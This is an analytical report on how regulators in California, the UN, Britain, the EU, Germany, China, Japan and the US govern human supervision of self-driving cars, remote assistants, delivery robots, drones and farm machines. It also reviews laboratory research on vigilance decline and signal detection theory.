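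Classification also determines whether a company's miles count towards the 50,000 required for driverless testing. Only autonomous miles driven under a testing permit count, so rides with a Level 2 system do not. Tesla holds the permit for testing with a driver, but by February 2026 it had not applied for any other. Newsmax reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and 562 miles in total since 2016. Waymo logged more than 13 million between 2014 and 2023.

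Other ride companies disagree about whether this boundary is in the right place. In comments to the CPUC, Tesla (2026) agreed with Lyft that cars with Level 2 systems should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programmes, because the Vehicle Code does not class them as autonomous. Tesla said it would accept reasonable rules for Level 2 ride services in a separate proceeding. Uber asked the commission to distinguish clearly between the two kinds of vehicle and to regulate how companies market rides with Level 2 systems. Tesla opposed this proposal.

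Tesla's reading of the law seems right, but a paying passenger depends on the driver's attention just as much as a passenger in a test vehicle does. Tesla also claims that a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident with the system engaged. That figure describes the system and an attentive driver working together, so if it is accurate, it is a reason to make sure drivers keep watching. Tesla says it trains its drivers and audits them afterwards, but under its own standards.

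The DMV could try to reclassify the cars. Its definition includes vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5, and the agency can use media reports as evidence. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly said that a driverless service in California is months away. Tesla could reply that its future plans don't change the level of the software its drivers use today.

A later decision left the classification in place. On 3 December 2026 the CPUC voted 5–0 to allow airport pickups and drop-offs in all four of its autonomous vehicle programmes, if the airport consents, but it issued no new permits. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* explains that the old airport restrictions never applied to Tesla's service, because the state treats it as a chauffeured ride. Tesla has needed only the permission of San José's airport,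 which it obtained in October 2025.

### Warnings for a supervising driver

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems, which California's permits do not cover. It applies in countries that use UN type approval, including those of the European Union. The manufacturer must show that the car monitors whether the driver is engaged, based on their hands on the wheel and where they are looking.

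The car must display a request to look back at the road within five seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must escalate the warning within about three more seconds by adding sound or vibration. If the driver remains inattentive, the car instructs them to take control. If that also fails, the car treats the driver as unavailable and brings itself to a stop. The regulation also requires manufacturers to make the system lock out persistently inattentive drivers until the next time the car starts.

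At 100 km/h, a car can travel about 220 metres in the eight seconds before the warning escalates, so the warnings will not reliably save a driver who looks down just as the ladder in the earlier example comes into view. They can, however, shorten long lapses and discourage new ones. They are also stricter than the older UN rules for lane-centring systems in Regulation 79, which relied on the driver's hands alone and allowed 15 seconds before the first warning. Adding a check on gaze is a clear improvement because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The road studies discussed later test whether these warnings keep drivers attentive.

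The European Union also requires monitoring in cars that people drive by hand. Since July 2026, every new car has needed a distraction warning that sounds if the driver looks down for about 3.5 seconds at more than 50 km/h, or 6 seconds at between 20 and 50 km/h. It must also have a drowsiness warning that comes by the time the driver reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, when a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. The drowsiness warning is unusual among these requirements because it addresses tiredness over hours rather than lapses of a few seconds, as the gaze limits do. Neither warning measures whether a driver has become complacent over months of use.

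### Availability checks for a fallback user

A fallback user is allowed to look away from the road and so needs a different kind of check. UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

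The car must check that the user is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. If the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must demand that they take over. It must also look for signs that the user could respond, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the user as unavailable and issue a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must demand a takeover.

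After the car makes that demand, it keeps driving and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. Unless it has a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before beginning an emergency stopping manoeuvre. The user therefore normally has at least 10 seconds to respond, which is more definite than the "several seconds" in SAE International's definition. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. During the manoeuvre, it slows in its lane or moves out of it, braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared in normal circumstances, and switches on its hazard lights.

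If the user falls asleep, the car might take 30 seconds to classify them as unavailable, warn them for another 15 and then wait 10 more before starting to stop. This 55-second delay is acceptable only because the automated driving system is supposed to handle everything on the road in the meantime. It would be too long with a driver assistance system, which may need the driver to take over at any instant.

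The availability check is also a poor test of whether the user knows what is happening around the car. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so they can pass it without knowing that a lorry is alongside. Regulation 157 partly addresses this at the handover. After the car demands a takeover and the user takes hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. It must also switch off any film or other entertainment on the car's own screens as soon as it issues the demand, although it can't do the same to a phone. A brief look at the road doesn't guarantee that the user has understood the traffic. Whether they have is one of the main questions for the simulator experiments.

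On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It applies beyond motorways and covers cars with or without a fallback user. A system that depends on a fallback user must check that the user is available, issue a clear request to take over and remain safe if nobody responds. Because the regulation covers so many kinds of vehicle, it relies heavily on a safety case and on audits of the manufacturer, whereas Regulation 157 sets fixed times in seconds. This lets a manufacturer justify a longer handover for a difficult road, but outsiders will find it harder to tell how much time a particular user will get. UN regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so this one should apply from early 2027.

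### Britain's user-in-charge

Under section 1 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs continuous supervision therefore can't qualify as self-driving, however capable it is, and its driver keeps all the usual legal duties.

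The Act creates a separate role for someone in a car that does qualify but may need a person for part of the journey. This "user-in-charge" is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while the automated feature is engaged. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance, but generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If it runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation is answerable to regulators.

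A car can end this protection by issuing a "transition demand", which requires the user to take control by the end of a set period. The car must keep driving safely during that period and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act requires enough time for the user to prepare and take over but doesn't specify how many seconds, so the time will depend on the authorisation for each type of vehicle. After the period ends, the user can be liable for the driving again, even if they haven't touched the wheel.

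The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, argued that a user-in-charge should have to react only to a clear transition demand. SAE International, by contrast, expects its fallback user to notice a burst tyre without being prompted. The British approach is more realistic about people who are allowed to stop watching. It also requires more of the manufacturer, because the car must detect every problem for which it needs help.

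Much of the system still depends on secondary legislation. The government has said it plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and until then nobody can gain the user-in-charge's immunity.

### Driver monitoring under US federal rules

No US federal motor vehicle safety standard requires a driver monitoring system, even in cars with Level 2 systems. Manufacturers decide whether to use a camera, a sensor in the steering wheel or both, and how long to wait before warning the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems.

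In Section 24209 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told the transport department to research driver monitoring as a way to reduce distraction, disengagement, complacency and foreseeable misuse of driver assistance. If the research supports a standard, the department is supposed to begin making one. Another section of the law required a rule by November 2024 on technology to prevent impaired driving, and NHTSA missed that deadline. Such a rule might put cameras in more cars, though mainly to detect drunk drivers.

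NHTSA can also treat weak driver monitoring as a safety defect. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings to its Autopilot driver assistance system. A recall addresses one manufacturer's product after problems have appeared, so it doesn't set a minimum standard for other companies.

The federal limits on truckers' hours apply nationwide, including to test drivers of autonomous trucks that travel between states. A test driver in a heavy truck can therefore break federal law by supervising the truck for a twelfth hour. No federal rule limits how long the owner of a car with a Level 2 system can supervise it in a day, or requires the car to monitor the owner's eyes.

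| Who watches | What they must do | How the rules check attention | Limit on duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver of an ordinary car, California | Monitor the road, vehicle and system; take over immediately | Training and driving record; no driver camera required | None in the testing rules; a general 10-hour limit may apply |
| Test driver of a heavy truck, California | The same | The same, plus drug and alcohol tests | 11 hours of driving between states; 12 within California |
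| Driver in Tesla's California ride service | Supervise a Level 2 system continuously | No test-driver rules; Tesla says it audits its drivers | 10 hours under the Vehicle Code |
| Supervising driver, UN Regulation 171 | Watch the road and be ready to take control at once | Hands and gaze; first warning after at most 5 seconds of looking away | None |
| Fallback user, UN Regulation 157 | Take over on request, normally with at least 10 seconds | Seat, belt and two signs of availability within 30 seconds | None |
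| Fallback user, UN regulation of June 2026 | Take over on request | Availability check, which the manufacturer justifies in its safety case | No general limit |
| User-in-charge, Britain | Stay fit to drive; take control by the end of a transition demand | Conditions set in each vehicle's authorisation | None in the Act |
| Owner of a car with a Level 2 system, US federal rules | Supervise continuously | No federal monitoring requirement | None |

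## Rules for remote staff, delivery robots, drones and farm machines

A remote supervisor depends on what the vehicle sends, and may not know that something is wrong if the video freezes or no alert arrives. Rules for remote supervision therefore have to address questions that rarely arise inside a car, such as how many machines one person may supervise and what should prompt that person to check a particular one.

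### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

California holds remote drivers to much the same standards as test drivers. The DMV has called a remote driver "akin to a test driver", according to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA. The 2026 text of the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each remote driver to hold an individual permit and have a driving record as clean as a test driver's. The company must describe which driving tasks it may assign, in what circumstances, and how it chooses the people who perform them.

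Section 227.38 also requires the company to describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue, but it sets no maximum shift, minimum break or measure of alertness. The department therefore has no number in the text for judging whether a proposed shift is too long. Fixed limits apply only to remote drivers of heavy trucks.

A remote assistant needs no permit, but Section 227.40 requires a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request the assistant will handle. Instead of providing a fatigue plan, the company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. The rules do not set this number either.

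The California DMV proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the proposal after companies objected. It accepted that assistants only guide a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving, and added that permits would be a burden because assistants may frequently join or leave a company. The argument about control is reasonable for most requests, but weaker when an assistant sends a car into an area that the car's software had rejected. High turnover is not a good reason to check assistants less, because it means that many of them will be new to the work.

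The safety case for driverless testing must cover the information a remote assistant receives, including camera images, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. Delay matters even more for a remote driver. With a half-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 7 metres ahead of its position on the screen.

### From supervising the driving to monitoring the equipment

California used to define the job differently. In the 2018 version of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a test vehicle needed a test driver or remote operator to "continuously supervise" its driving. A remote operator was a licensed person who "engages and monitors" the vehicle. Read literally, the definition meant that somebody was watching the driving whenever the car moved.

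The 2026 definition instead describes a vehicle that can operate without a person controlling or monitoring it. To test without a driver, a company must certify that it has a "system and process" to continuously monitor the vehicle's status and functionality, along with its communication link, over a redundant network. Software could do most of this by checking the sensors, brakes and connection and alerting someone when a reading looks wrong. According to the California State Assembly paper, the 2018 rules also required a link that reported the vehicle's location and status to a remote operator. Monitoring the equipment therefore isn't new, but the definition no longer includes a person who supervises the driving.

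Monitoring a car's equipment would not reveal that the car had passed a stopped school bus if its sensors, brakes and connection were all working.

Still, the new wording is closer to how robotaxi companies operate. Waymo says its assistants respond only when a car sends a question about an ambiguous situation and do not passively monitor its cars, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026). The company also says it uses no remote drivers.

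The 2018 text also helps to explain the odd "or" in the 2026 version of the test driver's duty. In 2018, a test driver had to be either in physical control of the vehicle or actively monitoring it and able to take over, so the "or" separated driving by hand from supervising the software. The 2026 version replaced physical control with "situational awareness" but kept the "or", which looks like a drafting accident.

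### Thirty seconds to answer a call

California's rules on emergency calls are much more exact, with a 30-second limit that applies to both a company's emergency line and the voice link in each driverless car.

The Vehicle Code requires the person who answers the line to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". This presumably means that the operator can quickly look up any car's position and condition, since nobody can maintain situational awareness, as psychologists define it, of hundreds of moving cars. The DMV's version requires awareness of "the autonomous vehicle", which is achievable once the caller has identified the car causing the trouble.

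Remote staff may respond promptly and still be unable to fix the problem quickly. In August 2025, an autonomous vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

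Companies certify that they meet the 30-second standard when they apply for a driverless testing permit. While the rules were in draft, SFMTA asked the department to collect monthly figures on how many calls companies connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and complained that neither the draft nor the official explanation mentioned such figures. The request was sensible, because call logs would show whether companies met the standard they had certified, including on the night of a blackout.

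The department does collect reports of "vehicle immobilizations", but these leave out some delays. A stop counts only if the car is in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a junction for ten minutes until an assistant's advice gets it moving, the company doesn't have to report it. According to the California State Assembly paper, the Waymo cars that stopped in the San Francisco blackout eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. Many of those 1,593 stops might therefore not have counted.

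### The staffing ratio that California dropped

The blackout led Senator Dave Cortese to seek a fixed staffing ratio, the number of machines one supervisor is responsible for at a time. His bill, SB 1246, at first required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis. An amendment changed this to one for every five.

Waymo's ratio was far from either figure. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each assistant actually covers fewer cars because some are always parked, but the committee could not establish how many. At one assistant for every five cars, Waymo would need 600 assistants if the whole fleet were on the road.

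The committee's analysis cited a study, discussed later, in which people performed best when supervising about five vehicles. The participants watched the vehicles, whereas Waymo's assistants wait for requests, so the result is weak evidence of how many assistants Waymo needs. That number depends mostly on how often cars send requests and how long each one takes to handle.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and that each request takes one minute. On average, 3,000 × 1/60 = 50 assistants are busy, and a staff of 70 can probably cope. If a blackout makes every car ask twice an hour, the work requires 100 assistants, so with 70 on duty the queue grows until the blackout ends. With 600 on duty, the company could easily handle the surge, but on a normal day each assistant would work for five minutes an hour and wait for the other 55. A fixed ratio therefore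 protects against surges but leaves assistants idle for much of the time, which creates attention problems.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association objected to putting any ratio in a statute and wanted to see how the 30-second rule worked first. The union SEIU sponsored the bill. A ratio would also create jobs, and the legislature's stated concerns included displaced transport workers.

The legislature removed the one-to-three ratio before passing SB 1246. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, although the site's summary still includes the removed ratio.

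Instead of meeting a ratio, a company must have enough staff to "immediately respond" to every call or incident for which a vehicle or official requests support. It must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that it identifies in its planning. The law excuses a slow response if a wider telecommunications failure has cut off the cars, which could easily happen in a power cut, but not merely because too many cars asked for help at once.

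For staff who answer requests, this rule is better than a ratio because it regulates the result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. It may be hard to enforce. The DMV cannot renew a permit unless the company certifies that it complies, but the law's new fines are for failing to send help to the scene. A company must immediately send a technician to a car that has crashed or is blocking traffic, and a court can fine it up to $5,000 for each failure, or up to $10,000 if the car obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

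The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States. Earlier versions would have applied this to assistants too. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The company says none of them drive, so the final version lets them stay there.

### Remote supervision in Europe and Asia

Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under a human "technical supervisor". When a vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must switch off the driving function without delay if the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and must contact any passengers after the vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition.

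The vehicle must reject an instruction that would endanger people. This gives some protection if an assistant mistakes a solid object for an empty bag, provided the software detects the danger. German law has concentrated on supervisors' qualifications and sets neither a response time in seconds nor a number of vehicles per supervisor. The 2022 ordinance that implements the law required an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, which helps a supervisor understand a fault but probably does little to keep them attentive between alerts. Remote driving comes under a separate ordinance, in force since December 2025.

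Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a company licensed to operate vehicles with no user-in-charge will have general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them. "Detecting" is stronger than the wording in most rules for remote staff, but the company can meet the duty with software, staff or both.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully automated taxis to operate with remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees. There must be at least one officer for every three vehicles. Taxis with a lower level of automation need a driver or safety officer on board. An inspector can easily check the ratio by counting officers and cars, but this doesn't show whether the officers are paying attention.

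In Japan, a 2023 change to the Road Traffic Act requires an operator of driverless vehicles to appoint a supervisor, who may work on board or remotely. A remote supervisor must keep checking that the monitoring equipment works and immediately end the automated trip if it doesn't. This duty is unusually modest, since it doesn't require the supervisor to notice what the cameras show. The Act doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

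### Delivery robots on pavements

Many American states have special laws for "personal delivery devices", small electric robots that carry food or parcels along pavements. A common legal speed limit is 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres per second. The robots are much lighter than cars, but they share the pavement with people who may not see or hear them coming.

Ohio's 2017 law lets a business use delivery robots only if an operator is "actively controlling or monitoring" each robot's navigation and operation. The law requires this even though it defines the robot as a device whose technology may allow it to run without active control or monitoring.

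The law doesn't define "actively". An operator with one robot's camera view on the screen is clearly monitoring it, but it is much less clear whether an operator who sees twenty robots as dots on a map is monitoring them. The law doesn't set a ratio of robots to operators, limit shifts, or require the company to record how often operators miss a hazard.

Texas chose weaker wording in 2019, requiring only that an agent of the business have the *capability* to monitor or control the robot. A company can comply with an employee who never looks at the robot, as long as they have the equipment to monitor or control it. This wording is easier to comply with honestly when one person looks after many robots. But a wheelchair user who finds a robot blocking a kerb ramp can count only on there being someone who could help if alerted.

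### Drones and the one-pilot rule

Of the regulators described here, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the strictest general limit on how many vehicles one person may operate. Part 107 of its rules, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds, prohibits a person from acting as pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver.

Part 107 also requires the pilot, or a visual observer who assists the pilot, to be able to keep the aircraft in sight, know its position and direction, and check the airspace for other traffic, and to use that ability throughout the flight. This is a requirement for continuous supervision, and it is clearer than California's wording for test drivers. A typical small drone's battery lasts perhaps half an hour, so a single flight demands attention for minutes rather than hours, although a pilot may fly many times in a day.

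To get a certificate, a drone pilot must pass a written test on subjects such as weather and airspace. The FAA requires no flight test under Part 107 and doesn't measure how reliably a person spots an approaching helicopter after 20 uneventful minutes.

Companies that want one pilot to oversee several drones, or want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, must persuade the FAA that they can do so safely. Many have obtained waivers, while large delivery services have used exemptions and a certificate like a small airline's. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, to replace much of this case-by-case approval. Until a final version takes effect, operators need individual permission.

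Under the proposal, the aircraft would largely fly themselves. A "flight coordinator" would oversee them and intervene when necessary, but wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. A company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 delivery drones active at once. That cap applies to the whole company, not to each coordinator. The proposal would replace a limit on how many aircraft one person can watch with rules about the equipment and the organisation, much as California has done for cars.

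### The operator at a tractor's controls

California's workplace safety rules are much older than its rules for autonomous cars. Section 3441 of its farm equipment rules requires self-propelled machinery moving under its own power to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls". A narrow exception allows the operator of a slow machine that follows a furrow to walk nearby with a good view of the machine's path and of other workers.

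The rule requires the operator to be at the controls, so someone in the cab who is looking back at a plough, or at a phone, still complies. Before tractors could steer themselves, a driver who stopped paying attention would soon leave the row, so the work kept drivers reasonably alert. Satellite guidance removed that check years ago. A driver can now spend a ten-hour day in a self-steering tractor, paying little attention, without breaking the rule.

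Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors that can work without a driver, petitioned the state's safety standards board in 2021 to change the rule. The board refused in 2022, and one of its main concerns was the shortage of safety data. Manufacturers argue that taking people out of the cab protects them from rollovers, dust and pesticides. Farmworkers' advocates worry more about people on foot in the same field, whom the software may fail to detect among vines or tall crops.

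Both arguments are about real dangers, but to different people. A rule meant to protect the driver has little purpose once a tractor can work without one. To protect a picker in the next row, the state needs to know whether a person in the cab would notice the picker sooner than the machine's cameras would. Farmers in other states can already use driverless tractors, and data from those tractors could help answer this question if companies published it.

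### The EU's rules for machinery and AI

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will cover many autonomous machines that aren't road vehicles, such as weeding robots and warehouse carriers. It describes a "supervisory function", which lets a person remotely receive information or alerts from a machine and give it limited orders. The regulation calls this supervision "non-permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time.

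A machine that needs this function must not operate while the function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area directly or through cameras. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need their intervention.

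That last requirement is the most ambitious, because it moves the task of noticing problems from the person to the machine. But it leaves the same gap as a Level 3 car's request to take over, because a weeding robot that mistakes a crouching worker for a bush won't alert anyone.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies more generally to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their designers must make it possible for people to oversee them effectively, notice anomalies, and intervene or stop them. The overseers must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Few other rules covered here identify this problem, which is automation complacency or something very close to it. However, being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and the article sets no test of whether oversight works.

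A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Cars, tractors and aircraft have their own approval laws, and requirements like those of Article 14 will apply to these vehicles only if the European Commission adds them to those laws.

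### Presence, response time and the ability to notice

| Rule | Presence or availability | Response time | Check on the ability to notice failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, remote driver | A permitted person drives in real time | None stated; the person is already driving | Training assessment; no detection test |
| California, remote assistant | The company decides how many it needs | 30 seconds for emergency calls; "immediately" for all requests from July 2028 | Assessment of readiness to respond |
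| Germany, technical supervisor | Available while the vehicle operates | Without delay after certain alerts | Technical qualifications |
| China, remote safety officer | At least one for three fully automated taxis | No general figure | None in the ratio |
| Ohio, delivery robot | An operator actively controls or monitors | None | None |
| US drones, Part 107 | One pilot per aircraft, within sight | None stated; the pilot or observer must watch throughout | Written knowledge test |
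| California, tractor | An operator at the controls | None | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervisory function active; the person need not watch permanently | None in seconds | The machine must raise the alert |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to oversee the system | None in seconds | Design must let people detect anomalies; no set test |

California comes closest to testing remote workers themselves. Its training assessments must show whether a worker is ready to respond to each type of task. But a worker could pass by handling every request well and still be poor at noticing a problem when no request comes in.

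Regulators can ask for more, as airport security shows. EU aviation security rules provide for luggage X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into scans of real bags and record whether the screener spots them. A remote centre could similarly play recordings of missed pedestrians or blocked ambulances on its staff's screens during ordinary shifts. The regulator could then compare how many failures people catch in the first and seventh hours of a shift, and in their first week and sixth month on the job. Testing a driver in a moving car this way would be much harder, because a staged failure on a public road could hurt someone.

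## Laboratory experiments and theories of sustained attention

Since the Second World War, psychologists have compared how people perform early and late in a watch. British aircrews searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines watched radar screens for hours, looking for small blips. They missed more of them as time went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. According to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on.

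### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's observers sat in front of a plain white surface on which a 6-inch pointer moved in a circle, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to report it. The jump was brief but easy to see for anyone watching for it. There were about 12 double steps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, so roughly one movement in 150 was a signal.

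In the two-hour version, which Mackworth published in 1948, observers missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Most of the decline therefore came between the first and second half-hours. According to the National Academies, the decline in later experiments was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes.

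Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a short account of the experiments, reports that observers who rested for half an hour after their first 30 minutes recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for telephone instructions. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it rose sharply when a message came after an hour urging them to try harder. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone", where they should expect more signals, but this warning made no difference. Noyes, in a history of the subject, adds that feedback and shorter working periods helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

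Truckers must take a break after eight hours of driving, which is too late to prevent the drop in attention that Mackworth measured within the first hour of a task.

Observers may become slower to notice signals even when they miss none. In an FAA experiment from the 1970s, 52 people monitored 16 targets on a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with 10 signals in each half-hour. Their responses slowed significantly during the session. An extra second may matter more to a driver on a motorway than to a radar operator.

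### Less able or more cautious

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at seeing them, or may want to be surer before reporting one. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities by also counting false alarms, which are reports of signals that weren't there.

Signal detection theory assumes that each look at the display produces some amount of evidence for a signal, which varies from look to look because perception is noisy. Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with an average of 0 when there is no signal, and the same curve shifted to a higher average when there is one. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion.

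Let H be the hit rate, the share of signals that the observer reports, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below its average. The criterion lies −z(F) above the average for non-signals and z(H) below the average for signals. Adding these distances gives

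d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Suppose an observer starts a watch with 88 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.175 + 1.645 = 2.82. By the end, hits have fallen to 70 per cent. If false alarms are still at 5 per cent, d′ is 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17, and the observer has become less able to tell signals from non-signals. But if false alarms have fallen to 1 per cent, d′ is 0.524 + 2.326 = 2.85, almost the same as at the start. In that case the observer can tell signals from non-signals about as well as before but requires more evidence before reporting a signal. The criterion has risen from 1.64 to 2.33 standard deviations above the non-signal average.

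An observer can reasonably become more cautious about reporting signals. In half an hour, the clock makes about 1,790 ordinary steps. An observer with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly report about 90 of them, while correctly reporting at most 12 double steps. Someone who begins by expecting frequent signals will learn that most of their reports are wrong and make fewer reports. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, describes a 1978 analysis by the psychologist A. Craig, who found that this adjustment could explain much of the decline in 30 published studies.

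For a test driver, a hit is a takeover when the software is about to make a dangerous mistake, and a false alarm is a takeover that wasn't needed. A company that criticises its drivers for unnecessary takeovers may make them wait for more evidence, and by then it may be too late to brake. Changing how the company treats false alarms could help these drivers. It would do little for a driver who no longer notices the hazard, because that driver needs a break or a clearer signal.

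### What See and colleagues found

Researchers disagreed from the start about why observers detect fewer signals over time. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By 1977, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had concluded that growing caution almost always explained part of the decline in detections and frequently explained all of it. When sensitivity fell, it fell by about 20 per cent.

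Raja Parasuraman then identified conditions in which sensitivity was likely to fall. In an experiment published in 1979, he played sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listeners had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others had to detect a tone that was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Sensitivity declined only when listeners had to compare from memory and the sounds came at the faster rate. Supervising a car can involve both kinds of judgement. A driver can see that a car is drifting by comparing its position with the lane line, but has to remember how the car normally brakes to notice that it is braking late.

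See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last part of the watch from sensitivity in the first part, then divided the result by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many that Parasuraman's earlier analysis would not have identified.

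The size of the fall depended on the task. When people compared physical features such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When both items were visible together, the effect was slightly smaller at faster event rates. The average of 0.73 therefore can't be used as an estimate for every monitoring task. It also doesn't measure the share of signals people missed, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

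The way these studies measured sensitivity may also have exaggerated its decline. Many observers make almost no false alarms from the start. If they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that may not be real. Thomson and colleagues (2016) tested this by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they included some names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into more false alarms. When they compared only responses to those names and to the real targets, people became more cautious over time but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that Thomson's group had ignored much of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that rejecting all evidence of reduced sensitivity goes too far.

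A simpler possibility is that the observer sometimes stops watching. Suppose the observer with 88 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms spends a fifth of the time daydreaming and reports nothing during those lapses. Hits fall to about 70 per cent and false alarms to 4 per cent, so the calculated d′ falls to 2.29, even though the observer's eyesight and judgement while watching are unchanged. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated lapses from the other changes by varying signal strength, since observers miss even very strong signals during a lapse. They found evidence of reduced sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses.

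Lapses seem the most worrying of these for driving, because most road hazards are obvious to someone who is looking at them. They are also the problem a driver monitoring system can best reduce, at least when the driver looks away. A camera is much less likely to detect a driver daydreaming with their eyes on the road.

### Overload and underload

Researchers also disagree about why attention fails over time. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended the resource-depletion account, in which watching continuously for rare signals uses up limited mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. According to underload accounts, attention fails instead because the task provides too little stimulation. In different versions of this explanation, people become drowsy, respond mindlessly, or start thinking about something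 more interesting.

Questionnaire results favour the resource account. Psychologists traditionally regarded vigilance tasks as tedious but undemanding, yet people who perform them report a high mental workload (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003). Grier and colleagues compared two tasks. In one, people pressed a button for each rare signal. In the other, they pressed it for every ordinary event and held back for a signal, which should make responding more routine and so more mindless. Performance declined in both tasks, and workload and stress were equally high. The result counts against mindlessness as the main cause, but it doesn't show that a mental resource ran out, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also hard work.

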